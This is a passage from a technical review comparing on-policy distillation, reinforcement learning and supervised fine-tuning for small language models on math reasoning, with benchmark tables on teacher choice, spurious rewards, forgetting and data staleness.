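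where the minimum and maximum are taken over those tokens. Scores run from −0.5 at the most certain position to −1 at the least certain. The reverse arrangement, with larger penalties where the student was more certain, made training unstable and ended slightly below the constant penalty.

Ding and Zhang argue that the penalty discourages stray tokens where the student is confident. They argue that where several continuations are plausible, it lowers the probability of whichever one the student sampled and so keeps the others available, including words such as "wait" that begin a check of earlier work.

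The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B on three mathematics competitions. The last column is the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Training | Thinking mode in the test | AIME 2024 | Average of three | Solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 13.4 | 9.6 | 31.1 |
| GRPO | Off | 34.0 | 24.8 | 54.4 |
| On-policy distillation | Off | 32.1 | 22.2 | 54.4 |
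| OPSA | Off | 48.9 | 35.8 | 65.6 |
| None | On | 46.6 | 35.2 | 71.1 |
| OPSA | On | 52.5 | 40.7 | 72.2 |

OPSA beat both distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher and RL with correct rewards. But switching thinking mode back on, without any training, gave almost the same average as OPSA. The average answer on AIME 2024 also grew from about 4,500 tokens to 23,200, which suggests that OPSA mostly restored an ability the student already had. When Ding and Zhang excluded positions where words like "wait" or "however" were among the five most likely tokens, most of the gain disappeared.

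The student trained by ordinary distillation also wrote much longer answers, about 15,300 tokens on average. The comparison between the two methods may therefore mostly reflect how far each restored long reasoning. With thinking mode on, OPSA added 5.5 points to the average, which is a better estimate of what it contributes beyond restoring long reasoning. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their method may do little to extend the range of problems a model can solve.

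### Different teachers, very different students

Li and colleagues found that the choice of teacher can decide whether distillation works at all, though it should hardly matter if any negative score were enough. Their student, R1-Distill-1.5B, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions by its R1 model. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, is the same model after further RL. The other, R1-Distill-7B, is a larger model that DeepSeek trained the same way as the student, and it is slightly better at mathematics than JustRL-1.5B. The student closed more than 80% of its gap to JustRL-1.5B but learned nothing from R1-Distill-7B.

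They also ran distillation in reverse, with JustRL-1.5B as the student and its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost nearly everything it had gained from RL. It fell to the same level when the teacher was R1-Distill-7B, even though that model performed slightly better than JustRL-1.5B. All these runs trained on the current student's text, and the teacher's scores for that text determined whether the student got better, stayed the same or got worse. A general penalty on unlikely tokens therefore can't be the whole explanation.

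From these and similar comparisons, Li and colleagues derive two conditions for success. The teacher must have learned something the student has not, usually through further RL. It must also reason in a way compatible with the student, which they measure by how many of the 16 most likely next tokens the two models share. This overlap rose from 72% to 91% in one successful run but barely changed in failing runs. An incompatible pair did better after the student first trained on 200,000 of the teacher's solutions, so off-policy data prepared the student to benefit from on-policy data.

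Li and colleagues also found that training only on the likely tokens shared by both models gave nearly the full benefit. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ding and Zhang, who traced the benefit to unlikely tokens, because the two papers restrict training in different ways. Ding and Zhang selected positions where the student had drawn an unlikely token, while Li and colleagues selected which candidate tokens to compare at every position. A token with a probability of 2% can count as unlikely for Ding and Zhang and still be among the 16 shared tokens.

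The most capable teacher can even produce the worst student. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four teachers: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of each with further GRPO training. The student of the strongest teacher, the GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B, stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. The GRPO-trained Qwen3-1.7B produced the best student.

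To explain this, Wang and colleagues subtract the teacher's average score per token on incorrect rollouts from its average on correct ones. The difference was negative for the strongest teacher, which means that teacher tended to score the student's wrong solutions higher than the correct ones. But a positive difference does not guarantee that the student will learn. In experiments by Li and colleagues, R1-Distill-7B separated correct from incorrect rollouts as well as JustRL-1.5B did, yet the student learned nothing from R1-Distill-7B.

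A teacher can be useful even on problems it gets wrong. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) chose 7,000 problems that two teachers both solved and 7,000 that both got wrong, then ran distillation on each set. The table shows the change in the student's average score on six competitions.

| Student | Teacher | Problems both teachers solved | Problems both got wrong |
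|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B (further RL) | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math (further RL) | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +0.2 | +1.2 |

The problems were sorted by a single attempt from each teacher, so a teacher may often solve some of the problems it "got wrong". Even so, the choice of teacher mattered far more than whether it had solved the problems, so the students must have learned a general way of working.

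To find out what that was, they separated the teacher's ranking of the next tokens from its uncertainty. At each position they rescaled one model's probabilities until its entropy matched another's, which leaves the ranking unchanged. They then built a teacher for R1-Distill-1.5B from the student's own rankings and JustRL-1.5B's entropy. Distilling a model into itself teaches it nothing, but this hybrid raised the student's average by 2.2 points after 100 updates, compared with 4.8 points when JustRL-1.5B itself was the teacher. Almost half of the teacher's benefit was thus available from its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability across tokens at each position.

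### On-policy sampling or sharpening

On-policy sampling alone can't explain these results, so they don't establish the strong form of the claim. Sampling explains why a student can improve with no teacher, but not why the same sampling led to collapse with a small positive score, or why some teachers had no effect and others undid earlier training. Sampling from the student determines which tokens training can adjust, but the direction of the adjustment depends on the signal. Ding and Zhang's method probably still needs the student's own samples. They did not apply their penalty to another model's text, but there it would suppress the tokens the student finds surprising, which are often the ones it most needs to learn.

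The other reading is that training only makes the student more likely to produce good answers it could already produce occasionally. Wang and colleagues tested this by sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. The distilled students were clearly ahead at up to 64 attempts, but the untrained model nearly caught up when both had many more. The Qwen team found gains at 64 attempts, but of only one problem per competition. Tests with a thousand attempts also have a weakness, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a model can sometimes guess the right one by luck.

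Sharpening fits most of the evidence from small models on mathematics, including the effect of turning on thinking mode. The teacher still plays an important role because it influences which of the student's habits become dominant. The further-trained teachers may have learned mainly to use old abilities more reliably, and their students could then gain the same reliability without repeating the RL. None of these experiments tests whether on-policy distillation can transfer a fact or method that never appears in the student's samples.

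### Do the results hold beyond Qwen?

Nearly all the students in these experiments are Qwen models or derived from them, and Qwen models can improve even when the training signal is very poor. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), RL with correct rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test by 29.1 points, and RL with random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two model families from other developers.

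Researchers disagree about the cause:

- *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. It can favor behavior that was already likely, even when the rewards are meaningless.
- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suspects that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate. On a newer, clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
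- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that such training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers.

Memorized tests can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated problems and versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later versions improved only with correct rewards. Versions saved after the developers began adding selected, task-focused text could also make large gains with random rewards.

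Mao and colleagues then trained two neighboring versions on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. The earlier version started at 2.5% accuracy and the later one at 13.5%. The table shows average gains in points over 16 runs.

| Who wrote the rollouts | Earlier version's gain | Later version's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later version | +2.9 | +13.7 |

Individual runs varied widely, and one reached 80%. On average, the later version gained more from the same data, so the result depended heavily on what the model had already learned. The earlier version also gained more from the later version's text than from its own. If an uninformative reward can have such effects, an improvement in a Qwen student is weak evidence that it learned something from a teacher or any other signal.

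Ding and Zhang also tested their teacher-free method on Olmo 3, a newer model in the OLMo family. It raised the average score on the three competitions by about 7 points for the standard version and by 5.4 for the version trained to reason at length. Qwen3-1.7B gained 26 points with thinking mode off and 5.5 with it on. Gains of roughly 5 to 7 points therefore appeared in both families, but the much larger gain appeared only in a Qwen model with thinking mode off. Ding and Zhang measured the teachers' noise only on a Qwen student, and the comparisons between teachers also used only Qwen-derived students.

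## Experiments that change the data source and the reward separately

Experiments that compare teachers change the training signal, but the student still writes the text. A more direct test of the on-policy explanation keeps the loss the same and changes who wrote the training text or how long ago they wrote it.

### The same loss on older data

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* removes parts of GRPO until only SFT remains. It drops the comparison with other answers to the same question and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A correct answer of at most 3,500 tokens earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0. Answers that earn 0 have no effect on the update, so the student trains to copy its own short, correct answers.

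With C for the set of answers that pass this filter, the average update is

Σ_{y in C} π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ π(C | x)

where π(C | x) is the total probability of passing. Copying fresh, filtered answers therefore raises the expected reward directly. The equation holds only if the current student wrote the answers, because the average uses the current probabilities.

Across five mathematics tests, the method shortened R1-Distill-1.5B's average answer from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%. ThinkPrune, an RL method with the same kind of reward, reached 56.8% accuracy with an average of 2,806 tokens.

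In a test with a 7-billion-parameter student, the off-policy variant lost accuracy. It used the same loss and filter as the original method but collected answers less often. It sampled eight answers to every question that the original method would use over 50 updates, trained once on the answers that passed the filter, and repeated this seven times. Training on data at most about 50 updates old was therefore enough to lower accuracy.

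Sampling at the wrong temperature also hurt training. At temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6, answers became too short and accuracy fell. At 1.2 and 1.5, training failed to converge. The student still wrote every answer, but the sampling probabilities differed from those the update assumes.

But changing how the loss is normalized was just as damaging. The method divides each answer's loss by the length of the longest answer in the batch. When the researchers divided by the answer's own length instead, answer length and accuracy fell almost to zero after about 250 updates. That run used fresh on-policy data throughout, so the details of the objective still mattered with on-policy data.

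### Learning from demonstrations without copying them

A developer who has demonstrations but no reward would normally use SFT. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used the same demonstrations for on-policy training instead. Their teacher is the model itself with a demonstration added to its prompt. The student sees only the question and learns by on-policy distillation.

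On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the tasks alone and 100% with the demonstration in its prompt. This prompted model, the teacher, also stayed fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the demonstrations.

In the table, "earlier abilities" is the average score on six unrelated tests, which was 65.5 before training.

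| New task | Score before | After SFT | After self-distillation | Earlier abilities after SFT | Earlier abilities after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SFT and self-distillation differ in the training signal as well as in who wrote the text, since SFT copies the demonstration and self-distillation matches the teacher's probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore added two controls on the tool-use task. In both, the same teacher wrote a fixed set of answers. The student copied those answers in one control and matched the teacher's probabilities on them in the other. Both controls did better than SFT trained on the original demonstrations, but worse than on-policy training.

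The second control is close to the clean test missing from the work on GKD, since it applies one teacher and one kind of signal to either the teacher's text or the student's. But in the on-policy runs the teacher's weights were a moving average of the student's, so the teacher improved during training while the offline text stayed the same. On-policy training did worse with a frozen teacher, so the improving teacher may account for part of the on-policy advantage.

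This result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that SFT on an RL-trained teacher's text was enough. The results may differ because a student without the demonstration can't reproduce a teacher that sees it. The setting is then misspecified, which is the case where the theory allows online data to help. But Gao and colleagues also gave the teacher extra text, and they found that fully on-policy training did worst. Their tasks ran over many turns, so a student's bad actions could accumulate, whereas the students here wrote a single answer.

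The quality of the teacher mattered as much as the source of the text. In one experiment, the model had to learn about natural disasters that happened after its original training. When the teacher's prompt included both an article and a worked answer, the student got 89% of questions fully right, compared with 80% for SFT. When the prompt included only the article, the student got 75%, even though it still wrote all the training text. Model size had a similar effect. On the science questions, self-distillation did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, which made poor use of demonstrations. It outscored SFT by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 points at 14 billion.

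Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also passed on odd habits to some students, which began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when there was no such text in the prompt.

### Filtered sampling and policy gradients

The opposite kind of experiment keeps the student's own samples and changes how training uses them. Filtered sampling, some versions of which are called RAFT or ReST-EM, discards wrong answers, while policy-gradient methods such as GRPO reduce their probability.

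*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on two models, tuning each method separately. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

| Training | Uses wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
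| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ is RAFT with a correction for samples that have become slightly out of date. It achieved 99% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 95% on the Llama model while training only on correct answers. It also improved faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. By then the RAFT++ model had become much less random, so it produced fewer different solutions.

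Reinforce, the simplest policy-gradient method here, gives a correct answer a weight of 1 and a wrong one a weight of −1. If all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, training lowers the probability of each, and that probability can move to any other answer. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the answers to the same problem, so when all of them are wrong, each gets a weight of zero. When Xiong and colleagues removed these problems from Reinforce's training data for the Llama model, the model improved substantially. Removing problems that the model always solved helped little. A version of Reinforce that dropped both kinds of problem scored 56.4 on Qwen and 28.5 on Llama, about the same as GRPO.

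These results show that negative weights add little in this setting once the data are fresh. But no run trained a model to imitate another model's answers, so the comparison doesn't test whether the data source explains the gap between imitation and RL.

Filtered sampling is limited because it produces little training data from problems the student rarely solves. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) explains this by treating the reasoning as a hidden step between the question and a known answer. In each round, the student samples reasoning and trains on the samples that lead to that answer. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, it needs 100 attempts on average to produce one usable sample. With four attempts per problem, as in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, about 96% of such problems would contribute nothing in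 a given round.

### Training only on failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained some students only on their own correct answers and others only on their own wrong ones. In both cases, the current student wrote eight answers to each problem.

Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off reached 94.0% on MATH after training on failures alone, compared with 93.9% for GRPO. Training on successes alone did not improve the model. But before this training, the model scored 94.5% with thinking mode on, so training on failures may mostly have restored an existing ability. Training with fixed negative scores and no teacher seems to do the same.

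Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its successes improved its first-attempt accuracy but made its answers less varied. Given more than eight attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the original model. The model trained on failures did about as well as the original or better, even at 256 attempts.

In the arithmetic example, penalizing "=" after "4 + 3" moves probability to both multiplication signs, "×" and "·". Rewarding "×" takes probability from "=" but also from "·", which is just as correct. Repeated rewards can therefore eliminate good alternatives.

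The two studies disagree on two points. Xiong and colleagues found that problems with only wrong answers harmed a Llama model, while Zhu and colleagues trained successfully on wrong answers alone. Making wrong answers less likely helps only if the model has better answers for the probability to move to, and the Qwen models probably had more of them. Training only on correct answers nearly matched GRPO in Xiong and colleagues' study but failed with Qwen3-4B in Zhu and colleagues' study. Zhu and colleagues used only 7,500 problems, so repetition may have narrowed their model's answers sooner. In both studies, different signals led to different results even though every answer came from the current student, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim.

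### Negative examples written by someone else

Negative examples can also help when the student did not write them. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained models on right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. During one phase of training, each example improved accuracy much more when training included wrong answers than in SFT on right answers alone. Plausible wrong answers had the most influence, and training on right answers barely reduced the probability of those mistakes.

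A student's own failures are often plausible in this sense, which may be part of their value. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) produces plausible failures deliberately by training a separate model to write convincing but wrong solutions.

Even wrong solutions may be worth imitating. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions with wrong final answers greatly improved a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, although it remained 5% to 10% behind SFT on correct solutions. In the wrong solutions, R1 still checked its work and tried other approaches.

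In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on text it had not written, weighting that text by reward as in RL. The data were 8,321 human-written Python programs for 609 problems, each with a record of whether it worked. Programs that passed their tests received a reward of 1, and those that did not compile received −1. The training raised a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's MBPP score by 48%. They argue that human code is nearly on-policy for a model originally trained on human code.

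The gain did not last. The model peaked after four passes through the data, and by the seventh it solved nothing. All the model families they tested could collapse in this way. The probable reason is a difference in how the penalty fades. With fresh samples, the average push against a wrong answer y is

−π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = −∇ π(y | x)

which shrinks as the answer becomes rare. A fixed dataset presents the answer equally often however unlikely it has become, so the factor π(y | x) is missing and training keeps lowering a log probability that has no lower limit. Anand and colleagues found that the variance of these log probabilities stayed below 0.12 at low learning rates but exceeded 3,000 in two of the collapsed runs. Shuffled preference data may do harm for a similar reason.

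### What causes forgetting

Two papers from 2025 tried to find out which part of RL protects a model's earlier abilities.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on science questions with four methods, chosen to separate the effects of on-policy data from those of negative examples.

| | No negative examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO, a preference method |
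| The student's fresh text | Reinforce with weights of 1 and 0 | GRPO |

The researchers trained many versions with different settings to compare forgetting at the same score on the new task. The two methods that used the student's text forgot less, and negative examples made little difference. The RL runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so such a penalty can't explain the result either.

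Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with and without the penalty. The balance between learning and forgetting was about the same either way, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They also tested REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's comparison between answers. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

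| Trained task | SFT: gain, loss | REINFORCE: gain, loss | GRPO: gain, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |

GRPO and REINFORCE, the two on-policy methods, both forgot far less than SFT, but they learned very different amounts. On Countdown, GRPO gained eight times as much as REINFORCE from the same kind of data, and SFT also gained more than REINFORCE. The data source therefore explains forgetting much better than it explains learning.

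GRPO may have done better partly because it gives extra weight to rare successes. If one of eight answers is correct, GRPO gives it a weight of about 2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4. With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE gives the correct answer a weight of 1 and the others 0. All the models trained for only two passes through the data, so REINFORCE might have caught up with more training.

### Staying close to the starting model

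Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the result to how far training moves the model. They measure this distance with KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task, where π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one. In a small image-recognition experiment, the distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, far more than changes in the weights did. In language models it accounted for 71%. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments, so it is probably not a general law.

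Filtered sampling tends to keep the distance small. Let C again be the set of correct answers. For any policy q that produces only correct answers,

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₀ restricted to C) − log π₀(C)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the closest perfect policy is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. (This is the opposite direction of KL from the one that best predicted forgetting, but both were good predictors in the image experiment.)

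Suppose the student solves 4 + 3 × 5 correctly by starting with "3 × 5" in 20% of cases and with "5 × 3" in 5%. Removing the wrong answers leaves these two solutions in the ratio 80 to 20, and the resulting policy is at a distance of log 4, or 1.4, from the original student. If every demonstration starts with "5 × 3", the student must move log 20, or 3.0, to copy them. Both resulting policies are always right, but copying the demonstrations also means no longer starting with "3 × 5", which the task doesn't require.

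By this argument, suitable text from any source should work. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this in the image experiment, where a small network had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. SFT forgot more than RL when the correct labels were chosen arbitrarily, but less than RL when they were the ones closest to the network's existing outputs. Training on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting.

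Chen and colleagues reach a different conclusion from simulations with bell curves. When a single curve had to move to a new task, minimizing reverse KL on the curve's own samples lost slightly more of its old position than minimizing forward KL on samples from the target. With two curves, one representing old knowledge, the result reversed. Reverse KL moved the spare curve and left the old-knowledge curve nearly untouched, while forward KL lost some of the old knowledge. The simulations changed the data source and the direction of the KL together, so they don't show which was responsible.

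### Training on a model's own samples can still do harm

Self-SFT trains a model to copy the starting model's own correct answers. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way forgot much more than models trained with RL to a similar gain, even though those answers should be nearly ideal training data under the distance argument. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but then the model never learned the new task as well.

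Thinking Machines used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers. Training a model on its own ungraded samples should give an average update of zero, but every useful learning rate made the model worse at following instructions. Thinking Machines suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's distribution by chance, so the update changes the model, which makes the fixed samples off-policy and lets errors build up.

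Another of its experiments added knowledge of the company's internal documents to Qwen3-8B. The scores are the share of questions about the documents that the model answered correctly and its result on IF-eval, a test of following instructions.

| Training | Company documents | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
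| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The teacher in the last row was the original Qwen3-8B, and its prompts were unrelated to the documents. Distillation added only 4 points to the instruction score. Most of the difference between 45% and 83% came from the mixed training, which also used a smaller share of documents. Qwen3-8B wrote the chat answers in that mixture, and they preserved its abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B did, so the source of the answers mattered even under plain SFT.

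The self-distillation study tried the same repair on its science model. After SFT, the model's average score on earlier abilities was 53.4. Distillation from the original model raised it to 60.2, still short of the original 65.5, with almost no loss on the new task. Using on-policy training from the start instead of SFT gave 64.5.

### How fresh the data must be

Generating rollouts is slow, so developers of large RL systems often use *asynchronous* training, in which some machines generate rollouts while others update the model. The rollouts then come from a version of the student that is several updates old.

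Chen and colleagues tested a slower refresh with Iterative-SFT, in which the student writes new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Its accuracy was about the same as, or higher than, that of SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Using only the starting model's answers was not enough. They suggest that asynchronous sampling could also work, but tested regular refreshes instead. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, semi-online DPO also worked with a delay.

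The work on shorter reasoning found serious harm from data about 50 updates old, in a student that was learning to shorten its answers by about 70%. The number of updates is probably a poor measure of staleness, because a student's old answers go out of date sooner when it changes quickly. The studies also measured different things, and data fresh enough to prevent forgetting may be too old for learning a new way of reasoning.

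Developers can partly correct for staleness by weighting each token by

s = π_now(token | prefix) / π_then(token | prefix)

If a token's probability has risen from 20% to 30%, s is 1.5. RAFT++ uses this weight and clips it, so that a sample stops raising a token's probability once s exceeds 1.2. The two changes account for the improvement from 52.3 to 56.1 on the Qwen model. Weighting without clipping did worse than no correction, because a few large values of s could dominate an update.

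The correction works one token at a time, so the prefixes stay out of date. Correcting for a whole answer would mean multiplying the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens had become 1% more likely, the product would be about 21,000, which is far too large for stable training.

There is also little research on off-policy RL for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study algorithms that collect data during training but learn from older samples. A 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues describes one major family of such methods, off-policy actor-critic training, as largely unexplored.

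The table sets out the main comparisons.

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* | How often the student wrote new answers | Loss, filter and number of questions | Older data lost accuracy and shortened answers less |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026 | Whether teacher or student wrote the text | Type of teacher and signal | The student's text worked better, though its teacher also improved during training |
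| Xiong and colleagues | Whether training used wrong answers | Student's own samples | RAFT++ 56.1, GRPO 56.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Successes only or failures only | Student's own samples and the problems | Failures alone matched GRPO on Qwen3-4B, and successes alone did not help |
| Anand and colleagues | Length of training | Human-written programs and their rewards | Large early gains, then collapse |
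| Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025 | Data source and negative examples, separately | Starting model and task | The data source determined forgetting |
| Chen and colleagues, GRPO and REINFORCE | Drift penalty and comparison between answers | Student's own samples | Little forgetting in most runs, but very different gains |
| Chen and colleagues, Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT | How often the student wrote new answers | SFT loss and filter | A refresh on each pass prevented most forgetting |
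| Thinking Machines | Learning rate | The model's own unfiltered samples, copied by SFT | Every useful rate weakened instruction following |

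## Where data from a stronger model does better

In nearly all of these experiments, the student could already produce a good answer some of the time. When it can't, its own outputs contain few good answers to learn from, and a stronger model's text may supply them.

### A solution the student almost never writes

Suppose a student solves a problem once in a million attempts. GRPO with eight rollouts per problem gets no learning signal from a group in which all eight fail, so it would need about 125,000 groups on average to get any signal from this problem. SFT can start immediately with one correct solution from a teacher.

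The average push toward a correct solution y is

SFT on y: ∇ log π(y | x)

RL with a reward of 1: π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x)

so RL's is a million times weaker here. The extra factor is there because the student has to write a solution before RL can reinforce it. For this reason, researchers often say that SFT can add new outputs, while on-policy methods reweight existing ones.

Reweighting can still make a rare correct answer much more likely. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000, which raises a probability of one in a million to about 2%. With β = 0.05, the same probability rises to more than 99%. Reweighting can't raise a probability of exactly zero, but language models rarely assign one. The limit is therefore mostly the number of samples the developer can generate.

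Whether data from a stronger model does better also depends on why the student fails. If a solution takes 20 steps and the student gets each one right half the time, the student succeeds about once in a million attempts. On-policy distillation can help here, because the teacher scores every step and the student often takes the right one. But if the solution needs one theorem that the student almost never mentions, the teacher can rarely reward its use. Thinking Machines makes a similar point about its internal documents. The student had no knowledge of them, so the probability of the relevant tokens started at zero, and the student had to be trained on the documents before on-policy distillation.

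### Copying DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek compared the two approaches directly in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science, and another only with SFT on 800,000 samples produced with its much larger R1 model.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
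| SFT on R1's text | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

On every test, the student that never trained on its own outputs outscored the 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL. Even a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 outscored that model on AIME, with 55.5, although it did worse on science and programming.

This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim, but it doesn't show that on-policy training is unnecessary. R1 learned much of its reasoning through RL, so models trained on its text benefited from a more capable model's on-policy search. DeepSeek's early attempts to run RL on smaller models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models' longer answers tended to become repetitive. A later run on a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics did work, reaching 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek concludes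 that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

A later student, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, reached 86% on AIME 2024, according to Thinking Machines. Models of the same size trained with on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in the Qwen team's experiment and 70% in Thinking Machines' own. The teachers were different, and Thinking Machines notes that the number of training prompts behind the 86% is not specified. On-policy distillation from the DeepSeek student's teacher might have done as well or better. Still, the result shows that a small model trained to imitate fixed text can score higher than some models of its size trained with on-policy distillation.

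### Does RL teach a model to solve new problems?

If RL only reweights what a model can already write, the original model should solve the same problems when it gets enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p has a

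1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of solving it within k attempts.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If RL raises its success rate to 100% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 50%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

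Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter original model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. The original models could solve nearly every problem that their RL-trained versions could. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored higher than its original at every number of attempts.

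Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's correct answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution to 24 of the problems. Programs written for the coding problems had to pass tests that are nearly impossible to pass by guessing. RL also makes outputs less varied, but raising the RL-trained model's temperature to match the original's randomness did not close the gap. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the outcome.

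### Longer training and harder problems

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) cites one reply, the ProRL project, in which prolonged RL extended a model's abilities on letter puzzles it had handled poorly. In the paper's own experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 did not fully solve any puzzle in one family, given 128 attempts at each. After RL in several stages, it solved all 100 test puzzles.

Results in ordinary mathematics are weaker. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) collected high-school competition problems that a given starting model failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. They then gave further-trained versions of that model the same number of attempts.

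| Starting model | Further training | Problems the starting model failed | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | ProRL, first version | 115 | 7.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | ProRL, trained longer | 115 | 9.6% |
| R1-Distill-7B | Skywork-OR1 (RL) | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

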